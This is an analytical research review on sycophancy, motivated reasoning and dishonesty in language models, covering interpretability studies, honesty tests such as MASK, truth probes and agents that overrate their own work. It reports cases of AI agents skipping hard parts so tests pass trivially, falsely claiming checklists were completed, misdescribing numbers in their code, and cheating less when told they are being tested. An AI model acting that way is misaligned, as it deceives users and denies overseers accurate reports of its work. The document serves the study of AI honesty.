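If a model were only pretending to agree that Sydney is Australia's capital, it might settle on Canberra first and switch to Sydney in the last layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested for this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B by reading off which answer each layer of the network favoured. When the user gave no opinion, a preference for the correct answer developed from about layer 16. When the user gave a wrong opinion, a preference for the user's answer grew instead and dominated by about layer 19. The model never strongly favoured the correct answer. The paper describes this as an override of learned knowledge, but the opinion seems to have stopped the model from using that knowledge in the first place.

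Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found where in a model's layers a user's opinion begins to influence its answer. They ran the model on a question with and without the opinion, then copied its internal activations at one layer from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If this restored the correct answer, that layer must already have contained the opinion's influence. Copying began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12, but no answer could be read from the activations until layer 17.

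A few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, carried the user's opinion. On a set of questions chosen because the model had given in, copying the output of just four of these heads reduced agreement from 100 percent to 13.5 percent. The same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming hydrogen. Moving their output into an unrelated question did little to transfer the original answer. The heads seem to carry a pointer to the option the user prefers, which later layers use to look up an answer.

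This counts against the idea that the model disguises its answer at the last minute, but the model could still be either changing its answer or pretending. The pointer might mark an answer as probably right or as the one to say. There may also be more than one process, since a largely different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer.

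Chen and colleagues also compared the finished assistant with the base model, before any later training. Seven of the ten heads with the strongest effect were the same in both. The assistant's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the assistant. The effect of the heads that look up the answer hardly changed, going from 0.117 to 0.118. Later training therefore amplified the influence of stated opinions but barely changed the retrieval of facts, as we would expect if it changed how the model weighs evidence and not any particular belief. However, the comparison covers only one small model and cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of training on example dialogues.

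### Whether the correct answer survives

Pandey presents the strongest evidence that models detect when a user is wrong. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the attention heads that responded most differently to true and false statements also responded most differently to correct and incorrect opinions from a user. Switching off these shared heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreeing with false claims from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy at judging statements on their own barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey concludes that the models detect the user's error but still agree.

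The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half does not show pretence. Anyone who weighs a claim has to notice that it conflicts with what they thought before, as a doctor does when she accepts a colleague's diagnosis over her own. Switching off the heads made the model agree more, so they had been reducing its agreement with the user, as contrary evidence should. The model may have registered the error and then given the user's word more weight.

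Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, also found that models represent false agreement differently from true agreement. They compared agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5 with agreeing that it is 6. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. By layer 25, the similarity was 0.07. They could also increase false agreement by an average of about 17 percentage points while changing other behaviour by about 1 point. But on such easy problems the model almost never agreed with a false claim unless they intervened, so these cases provide little evidence about what happens when a user really does change the model's answer.

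Their result can be consistent with the pruning experiment, in which reducing sycophancy also reduced useful updating, because the two studies count different things as good agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues' model already had the correct answer, that 18 − 12 is 6, and could agree without changing it. In Shapira and colleagues' study, models had to give up a wrong answer because a source corrected them. An intervention could therefore preserve a model's ability to agree with what it already gets right and still damage its ability to accept corrections.

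Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) conclude in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* that the correct answer is erased, which is nearly the opposite of Pandey's conclusion. They trained probes to identify the correct option from a model's activations when it answered medical questions without a hint. When a wrong hint from a physician had changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy in the late layers fell from above 90 percent to about 5 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

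A score that low suggests the probes were detecting the hinted answer with high confidence. Because the model had originally answered these questions correctly, the probes may have learned to detect its choice rather than the truth, as with the logic puzzles. In that case, the score would show that the model's answer had changed internally, but not that the model had lost the knowledge behind its original answer. In one of the researchers' examples, Gemma still worked out the correct urine values for a diabetic patient in its written reasoning, then chose an option that contradicted them. Pandey's error signal and Joswin and colleagues' displaced answer could therefore exist in the same model at the same time.

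### Why expertise mattered in some studies and not in others

A model that treats opinions as evidence should give more weight to an expert's opinion, but Wang and colleagues found almost no such effect. They tested seven small models on a broad set of exam questions, presenting a randomly chosen wrong answer to each question as the user's opinion. The models agreed with the user 63.7 percent of the time on average, although this includes questions they could not have answered anyway. Whether users called themselves beginners or experts changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Saying "I believe" instead of "they believe" raised agreement by an average of 13.6 points. Both results fit deferring to the user better than weighing evidence.

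Joswin and colleagues found that wrong hints reduced models' accuracy much more when they came from experts. A wrong hint from a board-certified physician reduced accuracy to 15 percent in Llama, 29 percent in Qwen and 34 percent in Gemma. The same hint from a first-year medical student made almost no difference, and hints from speakers with intermediate training had effects in between.

Differences between the models cannot fully explain this conflict, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Joswin and colleagues point to a difference in the prompts. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, whereas Joswin and colleagues put it after the answer options, as Shapira and colleagues did in their examples. A speaker's rank may matter more when the model has already processed the relevant question. The kind of expertise also differed. A physician's rank is relevant to a medical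 question, and a third party's credentials may influence the model more than a user's description of themselves. An experiment that changed only the position of the opinion would help separate the effect of position from that of expertise.

### Proving a false theorem

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) tests whether models go along with a false statement when doing so takes pages of work. It alters 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that they ask for a proof of something false. One original problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none. GPT-5, the least sycophantic of the eleven models tested, wrote a "proof" of the false statement 28.5 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.1 percent. All eleven models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger at mathematics.

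The researchers recognised that a model might sincerely believe the false theorems, so they asked one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each one. It tried to do so in 97.7 percent of cases and misunderstood the problem in the rest. They take this as clear evidence that the instruction, not a belief, determines what the model tries to prove.

The check shows that the model had no firm belief in the false theorems before it read the request, but not what it treated as true while writing the proof. A request to prove something implies that it is true, so a model that gives users' words too much weight would accept the false theorem from one user and its opposite from another, and would behave exactly as Qwen3-4B did. A better test would be to ask the model neutrally whether each theorem is true, then ask again after it has written its proof.

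Two other results fit over-weighting fairly well. On the problems that required proofs, GPT-5 accepted 20.8 percent of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2 percent when it could not. A model with a weaker view should be easier to sway, though it may also just fail to notice the flaw. The researchers then made it appear that the model had invented the false theorem itself, so the user had expressed no opinion for it to flatter. GPT-5 did about as badly as before, and the weaker models did worse, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

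## Motivated reasoning in models' written reasoning

A model that tries to prove a false theorem has to write an argument for it. Many models also write a reasoning trace before they answer ordinary questions, and the trace might show a belief changing as the model reasons toward a conclusion it already favored, as in Kunda's account of motivated reasoning in people.

Suppose that raters have rewarded the shopping assistant for saying that phones support 5G, and a customer asks about one that does not. The trace and the answer could be related in three ways:

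1. **The trace leaves out the real process.** The assistant writes about the phone's chip, but it would have said "yes" whatever the chip was.
2. **The trace accurately records a biased process.** The assistant sees no 5G in the product table, reasons that tables often omit features and that most recent phones have it, and concludes "yes".
3. **The assistant reasons well and reports something else.** It works out that the phone lacks 5G, then tells the customer that it has it.

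The biased process is the closest to human self-deception, because the assistant reaches the false claim through reasons it actually uses. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish whether a model "says what it thinks", which researchers call faithfulness, from whether it "thinks what it wants to think". A model can do both, so a faithful trace can still record motivated reasoning.

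When a model reasons well but gives an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning, anyone who reads both the trace and the answer can see the mismatch. This can happen even when the model gets no reward for a false answer. In an example from *VIDEOP2R* (2025), a model reasoned correctly about how a statistic would change if one student's test score rose from 79 to 89, then gave the wrong answer.

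### Explanations that followed a bias

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant details can determine a model's answer while its explanation mentions only plausible reasons. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes one of Turpin's experiments, in which the correct option in every worked example was (a). The model then gave convoluted arguments for why (a) was also the answer to a new question.

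In the other, GPT-3.5 read about a Black man and a White woman and had to answer which of them was trying to buy drugs, or that there was no way to tell. In one version the woman fidgeted with her pockets and the man asked about prices, and in the second they swapped roles. GPT-3.5 chose the man both times. When he asked about prices, it cited that as a sign of buying, and when he fidgeted, it wrote that he might be looking for money or drugs. Its explanations never gave race as a reason.

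Park and colleagues suggest that self-deception "may have begun to emerge" in such reasoning, and they cite Trivers on how people shield themselves from unpleasant truths. They acknowledge that self-deception is hard to distinguish from ordinary error. The swapped roles do show that GPT-3.5 fitted its reasons to its conclusion. But it probably picked up the stereotype from its training text, and it gained nothing by accusing the man. This therefore looks more like prejudice with an invented justification than a belief held because it is convenient.

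Newer models often disclose more in their traces than in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4 percent of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5 percent. In 11.8 percent, the model acknowledged the hint in neither place.

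### Working backwards from a user's answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared, in one case, a model's written calculation with its internal computation. They built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, out of components that are easier to interpret. They used the copy to trace which components led to each step of an answer, then checked the result by suppressing the corresponding activity in the original model.

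The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot calculate directly, by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, but inside the network, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. The cosine is actually about 0.755.

When the researchers suppressed the components for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, Haiku's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the number the user suggested, Haiku's reasoning ended at the new number. On a problem it could solve, involving the square root of 0.64, Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

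Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls the backwards calculation a form of motivated reasoning. The written reasoning describes a calculation, but Haiku was searching for a number that would fit. Haiku did not give up a belief, though, because it had no way to find the cosine. In another example with the same cosine, it claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. The user's hint therefore seems to have replaced a guess rather than knowledge.

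This is a single, somewhat artificial example. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they present the successes. They could not explain why Haiku used the hint at all.

### Training a preference and then forbidding it

Howe and Carroll gave a model a motive by training it. They rewarded Llama 3 8B for one kind of choice, then gave it written principles that asked for the opposite. They did this in five settings:

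| What training rewarded | What the principles asked for |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Weighing and avoiding harm |
| Choosing a safe, middling outcome | Choosing the gamble |
| Choosing the gamble | Choosing the safe outcome |
| Waiting for a larger payoff | Taking a smaller payoff now |
| Taking a smaller payoff now | Waiting for the larger one |

In each of ten rounds of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, each with a reasoning trace and an answer. The researchers used the highest-scoring response as a good example and the lowest-scoring one as a bad example. The score depended on the answer, with a penalty for wrongly formatted reasoning, so nobody directly rewarded the model for making excuses.

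The principles appeared only in the tests, which used about 60 new prompts per setting. As training progressed, the models increasingly ignored the principles and did what training had rewarded, while arguing in their traces that this was consistent with the principles. One model reasoned that writing a racist essay would help society because it would anger people, raise awareness and so lead to change. Another had to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit but took the immediate payoff, reasoning that it might not need the larger payoff in a year.

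To measure this, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read each trace along with the prompt and the principles, and scored it from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). The average score rose steadily over training, and motivated reasoning increased in all five settings.

One of the researchers checked the judge by rating 50 responses from the eighth round of one setting. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46. Howe and Carroll then grouped the scores into 1–2 and 3–5 and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

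κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of cases in which the raters agreed, and c is the share in which they would be expected to agree by chance. Kappa was 0.80, which would mean the raters agreed in 90 percent of cases if chance agreement was 50 percent. This is good agreement, but the human rater was one of the researchers and checked only one setting.

The judge may also have been reacting to the conclusion rather than the reasoning. Reasoning rated fully genuine declined at about the same rate as obedience to the principles, as we would expect if the judge tended to call any argument for disobeying "motivated". Comparing scores only among responses that disobeyed would show whether the reasoning had become more strained. The judge could also miss motivated reasoning, since it gave a score of 1 to the argument about not needing the payoff in a year.

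The strongest evidence comes from the two models trained in opposite directions on the same kind of choice, one towards caution and the other towards risk. Each model found reasons for the choice its training had rewarded, even when the principles favoured the other one. If training had merely made Llama worse at reasoning, the two models should have made similar mistakes, but their mistakes went in opposite directions.

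The prompt may have encouraged this, because in the four settings without harmful requests, Howe and Carroll asked the model what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the principles. When they simply told the models to follow the principles, the models obeyed more often, but in most settings obedience still fell and motivated reasoning still rose over training, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment once, on one model family. They also found that the justifications could mislead small models that monitor reasoning.

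The experiment provides less evidence about belief. Whether to accept a gamble is partly a matter of preference, so a model that learns to favour gambles need not believe anything false. Claims in the traces are better candidates for changed beliefs, such as the claim that a racist essay would reduce racism or that a principle permits what it plainly forbids. Howe and Carroll did not test whether the models represented these claims as true.

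### Whether the conclusion comes first

If a model settles on a conclusion before it writes any reasons, its activations at that point might reveal that conclusion. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested this on Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They asked each multiple-choice question once without a hint, then again with a hint towards each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, or a tag labelling an option as correct.

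They called a response motivated if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, resistant if the model kept its original answer, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. For the expert and tag hints, they also discarded traces that mentioned the hint. They then trained probes on the activations to tell these responses apart.

Before the model had written anything, the probes could partly predict which responses would be motivated. Given one motivated response and one other response, they ranked the motivated one higher 65 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the hint. On the narrower task of distinguishing motivated responses from aligned ones, they did about as well as GPT-5-nano after it had read the whole trace. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, although the advantage was small for Llama.

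So the outcome is often partly predictable in advance, but the model may not yet have reached its conclusion. The early probe could be detecting uncertainty, for example, since a model that is unsure of an answer is easier to sway. The predictions are also right only 65 to 82 percent of the time, so the trace may still affect the result.

Another probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. At the end of the trace, it was right more than 86 percent of the time for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20 or 25 percent for guessing. It also worked when the model had rejected the hint, so its accuracy shows that the model still represented the hint, but not that the model had accepted it. In one set of Qwen's responses, the probe's accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the trace, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95 percent near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the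 model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, which is not quite the same as defending one conclusion throughout.

Their definition of "motivated" is also broader than Kunda's, because it includes following an expert's opinion and agreeing with a user. Both can be reasonable, and an expert's opinion is evidence. In reasonable cases, the fault is that the trace presents the answer as the model's own work.

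Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, went further by changing the conclusion themselves. They first found that, without any hint, the models' activations just before the reasoning trace predicted the final answer very well on three of four tasks, such as judging whether a statement contained an anachronism. The prediction was weaker on logic problems, where reasoning helped the models most.

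The researchers then pushed the model's activations towards the opposite answer while it reasoned. This often changed the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. Some of the resulting traces contained invented facts that supported the new answer. In one, the model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other traces, the model stated true facts and then gave an answer that did not follow from them.

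The invented facts are good evidence that a conclusion can shape the reasons for it. However, the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly rather than through the reasoning. The method rarely changed the answers of a model trained to reason at length.

Reasoning can also change the conclusion. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to track the likely answer through the reasoning traces of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify the final answer near the beginning of the trace, long before another model could identify it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started much less accurate and improved as the reasoning went on. Sudden realisations and changes of direction appeared in the text almost only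 on questions where the probes also showed a large shift, though not reliably at the same moment.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Biased reasoning is therefore more likely to affect a model's belief when the model starts out unsure.

But bad reasoning can change even a settled answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's trace with one containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its correct answers on the anachronism task, even though the models hardly needed to reason to answer those questions. This suggests how a model might persuade itself. Training would lead it to write a convenient argument, which would then affect its answer like any other text in the conversation.

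### How far the comparison with people holds

Models can start from a fixed conclusion and select or invent reasons for it. Like people in Kunda's account, they may be limited to conclusions they can find support for. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, hints changed answers to common-sense questions much more often than answers to algebra problems, where a model can check an option by calculating.

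Other results fit the comparison less well. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of political reasoning on language models and found that the models did not respond as people are expected to. This may be because people come to such a study with political loyalties, while a model may have no comparable motive unless training has given it one, as Howe and Carroll's training did.

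More reasoning sometimes leads models away from the convenient answer. In Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, where honesty had a downside, models became more likely to recommend honesty the longer they reasoned. The traces did not always indicate the model's final recommendation, so the written arguments cannot fully explain the effect.

The largest difference is how long the changed beliefs last. The debaters described earlier still held most of their shifted beliefs the next day. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7 percent of cases when a persuader gave it relevant information. But if its weights stay the same and it has no record of the conversation, it starts the next one with its original belief. None of the experiments on reasoning traces has shown that motivated reasoning lastingly changes what a model represents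 as true.

### An experiment on lasting change

Researchers could look for such a change by measuring the same belief before a trace, after it and in a fresh conversation. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) used part of this design. After persuasive messages had changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, the researchers asked the original question again without those messages, to verify that its belief had changed. This check cannot reveal a lasting change, because the model's weights stayed the same.

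The experiment therefore needs training between the measurements. Suppose that the shopping assistant initially doubts that the shop's own brand is the most reliable. This claim suits the test because the assistant would have to rely on its weights instead of a product table. The researchers would proceed as follows:

1. Measure how strongly the model represents the claim as true in a neutral conversation.
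2. Reward it for telling customers that the claim is true, and let it write a trace before each answer.
3. Fit a new truth probe to the trained model, using unrelated facts.
4. Apply the probe to the claim just before a trace, just after it, and in a fresh conversation with no customer.

The table illustrates three possible outcomes with invented numbers. Each number is a rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how strongly the trained model represents the claim as true. Before training, the rating is 0.1.

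| What training produced | Before the trace | After the trace | Fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim without belief | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A belief that the trace creates each time | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A lasting change of belief | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The middle row would be a kind of self-deception that people do not have. The model would talk itself into the claim for each customer, then start the next conversation doubting it again. A test for lying would detect a gap between what the model believes and what it says if applied at the beginning of the trace, but not if applied only at the end.

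The probe would need support from other measures, because it could be responding to the text of the trace. In the fresh conversation, the researchers could ask the assistant which brand a hospital should buy if it must avoid breakdowns. They should also train a second copy to favour a rival brand, as Howe and Carroll did with caution and risk, to check that each copy's belief moves in the direction its training rewarded. A third copy, rewarded for the same answers as the first but not allowed to write traces, would show whether the written reasons contributed to the change or the reward was enough by itself.

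## What honesty tests show when the belief itself has changed

To check whether a finished model is honest, developers usually ask it about a fact in a neutral setting, ask again in a situation that favours a false answer, and look for a contradiction. If training has changed the belief, the model gives the same false answer both times, so there is no contradiction to find.

### How MASK tests for lying

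MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, is a large test of this kind. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote about 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition whose truth they knew, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. In one example, the model plays the publicist of a celebrity family, and a local man asks whether one of the sons went to prison. The test works like this:

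1. The researchers give the model the prompt that puts it under pressure and record its statement.
2. They ask about the same proposition three times without pressure. If it has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions about related details.
3. Another language model works out what each response implies about the proposition. A hedged response such as "some people say" counts as taking no position.
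4. A program compares the results. If the statement contradicts the belief, the model has lied. If the belief contradicts the facts, the model is inaccurate. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the model has no belief on the matter, and the program doesn't count a lie.

The honesty score, 1 − P(lie), is the share of examples on which the model does not lie. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic results 86.4 percent of the time. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, and its answers matched the automatic results in 83.6 percent of cases.

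Scoring honesty separately from accuracy matters because a test that counted only correct answers would count knowledge as honesty. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

### Running the test on a changed belief

Suppose a developer applies MASK to the shopping assistant at four points in its training. The phone does not support 5G, and the pressure comes from instructions to sell it.

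| Stage of training | Neutral answers | Answer to the customer | Honesty result | Accuracy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No, no, no | No | Honest | Accurate |
| Early | No, no, no | Yes | Lie | Accurate |
| Middle | No, yes, yes | Yes | No lie counted | No belief |
| Late | Yes, yes, yes | Yes | Honest | Inaccurate |

The honesty score has already recovered by the third stage, when the assistant is merely inconsistent. The indirect questions help somewhat, because an assistant that had memorised a sales line without reasoning from it would probably fail them. But it would then be counted as having no belief, which also improves the score.

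Suppose a model lies about 40 of 100 products and has accurate beliefs about 90, including those 40. Further training changes its beliefs about 25 of the 40 to match what it tells customers. Its honesty score rises from 60 to 85 percent, and its accuracy falls from 90 to 65 percent. A developer who looked only at honesty would think the training had worked. The fall in accuracy is a warning, especially if concentrated in claims that help to sell phones, but it can be detected only where somebody knows the facts. Ren and colleagues deliberately left out subjective and widely debated claims. Beliefs about vague and uncheckable claims should be among the easiest for training to change.

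MASK can also count a sincere error as a lie. One of its six kinds of prompt tells the model the facts privately and encourages it to give the user a false account. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these examples include no neutral questions, because the facts are already in the prompt. The test therefore depends on the model believing what it has read. A model may not believe it, since Wei and colleagues' prosecutor became worse at recognising fabrications even when it had the evidence in front of it.

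### Probes fitted before and after the change

How a truth probe classifies a changed belief can depend on when the researcher fitted the probe. In a hypothetical model with only two activations, known truths lie at (2, 0) before training. Known falsehoods lie at (−2, 0), as does the claim that the phone supports 5G. A probe can classify these claims using only the first number.

Training then turns the truth direction by 60 degrees, slightly less than the average turn that Sturgeon and colleagues measured after character training. Known truths now lie at (1, 1.73), known falsehoods at (−1, −1.73), and the 5G claim at (−0.2, 1.2). The old probe gives the claim a score of −0.2, on the false side. A refitted probe gives it

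0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.87 × 1.2 ≈ 0.94

which is on the true side. With the old probe, a researcher would accuse the assistant of lying, and with the new one, the researcher would clear it.

In this example the refitted probe is the better guide to what the model now treats as true, so it shows no gap. A researcher using it alone would miss that the belief had changed. On a scale where known falsehoods score 0 and known truths score 1, the claim scored 0 on the old probe before training and scores about 0.74 on the refitted probe now. This comparison requires the old probe's reading from before training.

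Retraining the probe with the 5G claim labelled false would not solve the problem, because the probe could then learn some feature of such claims other than their truth, as Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe did.

FAR.AI's deception team (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, are more hopeful about probes. They argue that later training cannot easily replace a model's internal representations, because the model relies on them for so much else. That gives some reason to expect the truth direction to survive, but training can still change where a single claim falls along it. They also expect strategic deception to require a strong internal representation of the truth being concealed, but a model that believes its claim is not concealing anything.

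One of their proposals might still help. A researcher could ask the model whether it had answered as a fully informed user would expect, supply "yes" as its reply, and check whether that "yes" registers as a lie. An assistant with a false belief about 5G would pass, but one that had avoided checking, and internally represented that fact, might not.

### Agents that overrate their own work

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks and then report what they did, already make many false claims. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers its title's question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In its test, recent models' best attempts to invent a training method achieved at most 15 percent of the gains of one that human researchers had devised. It is hard to tell whether an agent that overstates its results believes what it reports.

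Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, describes many such reports. It draws mainly on Greenblatt's use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for unusually difficult tasks that were hard to check. The agents often skipped the trickier parts and announced that they had finished. One agent had to convert a program to a different way of running so that users could interrupt it. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed trivially. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

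Such quick admissions count against a settled false belief, since the agent could reach the right answer as soon as someone asked. They don't establish that it was aware of the problem when it wrote the report, because the question may have prompted it to check for the first time. Greenblatt also doubts that these models have much insight into their own motives. When one said it had been looking for an excuse to stop, its explanation may have been no more informative than another AI's reading of the transcript.

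Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie "directly, clearly, and in an obviously intentional way". The nearest case involved a safeguard that let an agent stop only after it output a sentence promising that it had completed a checklist. Agents sometimes output the sentence without completing the checklist, which Greenblatt calls clearly a lie. It might also be indifference to truth, if the agent treated the sentence as a password for stopping. Most of the other reports misled by omission, which MASK does not measure.

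Sincere error is more likely when another agent reviews or continues the work, as Greenblatt often arranged. These agents sometimes believed the first agent's report that it had accomplished something when it hadn't. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. The second agent could then repeat the exaggeration, and a lie detector applied to it would find nothing, because the evidence against the claim was in the first agent's conversation. Von Hippel and Trivers proposed that a human mind separates the truth from the part that speaks, and here the separation is between two agents.

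*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a more likely case of sincere error in a single agent. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. The agent then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This may have been an ordinary mistake, though a convenient one, since it turned a flaw in the experiment into a result. Asking the agent neutrally why so many answers were missing would help show whether it could have known better.

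None of the six recent models in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) met Epoch AI's standard for employees on real work tasks. A model that overrates its own work could miss such failings and sincerely report success. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so. Weak judgment alone therefore does not seem to explain the bias.

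A model's bias towards its own work when grading looks more like sincere error than an inflated report of success does, because grading is closer to neutral measurement. However, the model may favour its own work because the style is familiar, without having learned to overrate its work. Researchers could test this by rewording all the work being compared and hiding who produced it.

Another recent case looks more like lying. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. The model had written the code, so it had access to the correct numbers. On one task that invited cheating, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when told in the prompt that the environment was part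 of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. It therefore seems able to recognise conduct that testers would object to. The comparison measured shortcuts, not misreported numbers, so it is only indirect evidence that the false descriptions were lies. It is also a reason to distrust any honesty test that a model can recognise.

### Whether models are dishonest in the way people are

Some researchers think current models show a different kind of dishonesty from people. A person caught overselling their work often becomes defensive or tells more lies, whereas a model tends to admit the fault and then repeat it, as though it had no lasting aim to deceive.

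These researchers tested whether training on falsehoods would produce such an aim. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model guess the gender of bloggers from their posts and argue for its answer. It was wrong 29 percent of the time. They then trained some copies of the model on its arguments for wrong answers and others on its arguments for right ones. The two kinds of training had nearly identical effects on a test about topics that the Chinese government censors. In a stronger version, they trained the model on persuasive arguments for wrong answers, using posts from which a probe could recover the right gender 74 percent of the time. This pushed the model's answers slightly towards the Chinese Communist Party's framing of events but did not make the model lie more on MASK.

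The result suggests that learning to give wrong answers does not by itself make a model a general liar. But those wrong answers may not have been lies. The probe was right 74 percent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. This shows that the activations contained information about gender, but it does not show that the model believed the right answer. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found much more misalignment in models trained to assert falsehoods, perhaps because their models had strongly favoured the true outcome before training. The lack of a lasting aim to deceive is also compatible with indifference to truth or sincere error.

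### Why lies and confusion are hard to label

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, examined whether a detector can be trained to recognise lies of every kind. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They identified apparent lies by comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure, as MASK does. GPT-5 then reviewed the apparent lies with full information about the correct answers, and changed about 25 percent of the labels.

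The labels were least reliable for "self-sycophancy", in which a model judges a message differently when it seems to be the model's own. The review changed 46 percent of those labels. Part of the problem with sycophancy was random variation. A hint sometimes changed an answer towards the user's view and sometimes away from it, but the first labelling method counted every change towards the user as sycophantic. GPT-5 could not observe the models' beliefs either, so a changed label does not prove that the model was merely confused.

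The researchers trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to detect lies, using half of the types of lie for training and half for testing. The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the training types. On new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting the original model. Hopkins and colleagues suggest three reasons, and each makes some of the apparent lies look less like lies.

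In one setting, a star marked an answer as correct, and the model chose that answer even when it was wrong. The model then justified its choice with facts about the subject. If the process that produced the explanation had no access to the star's influence, the model was sincerely inventing a reason. Other false answers may be reflexes triggered by a cue, with no plan to mislead. A model playing a company's spokesman may also hold different beliefs in that role, in which case contradicting its neutral answer is not a lie. The study therefore shows that models contradict themselves under pressure, but it cannot show how many of the contradictions were lies.

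Researchers can instead use the random changes to estimate how many answers a hint biased, without knowing what the model believed in any particular case. Suppose that when a hint is added, 12 of 100 answers move towards the user's view and 8 move away from it. If chance moves answers equally in both directions, it accounts for about 8 of the 12, and the hint biased the remaining 4 or so.

### Tests that do not need a gap

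The most direct alternative is to compare the finished model with the version from before preference training. The developer asks both the same neutral questions and looks for beliefs that have moved towards what raters reward. This would catch the shopping assistant in the last row of the earlier table. However, outside investigators often cannot obtain the earlier version. Training also corrects errors, so a changed belief is not necessarily worse. The comparison cannot help with an agent's report on a task it has just done, because the earlier version has no belief about that task.

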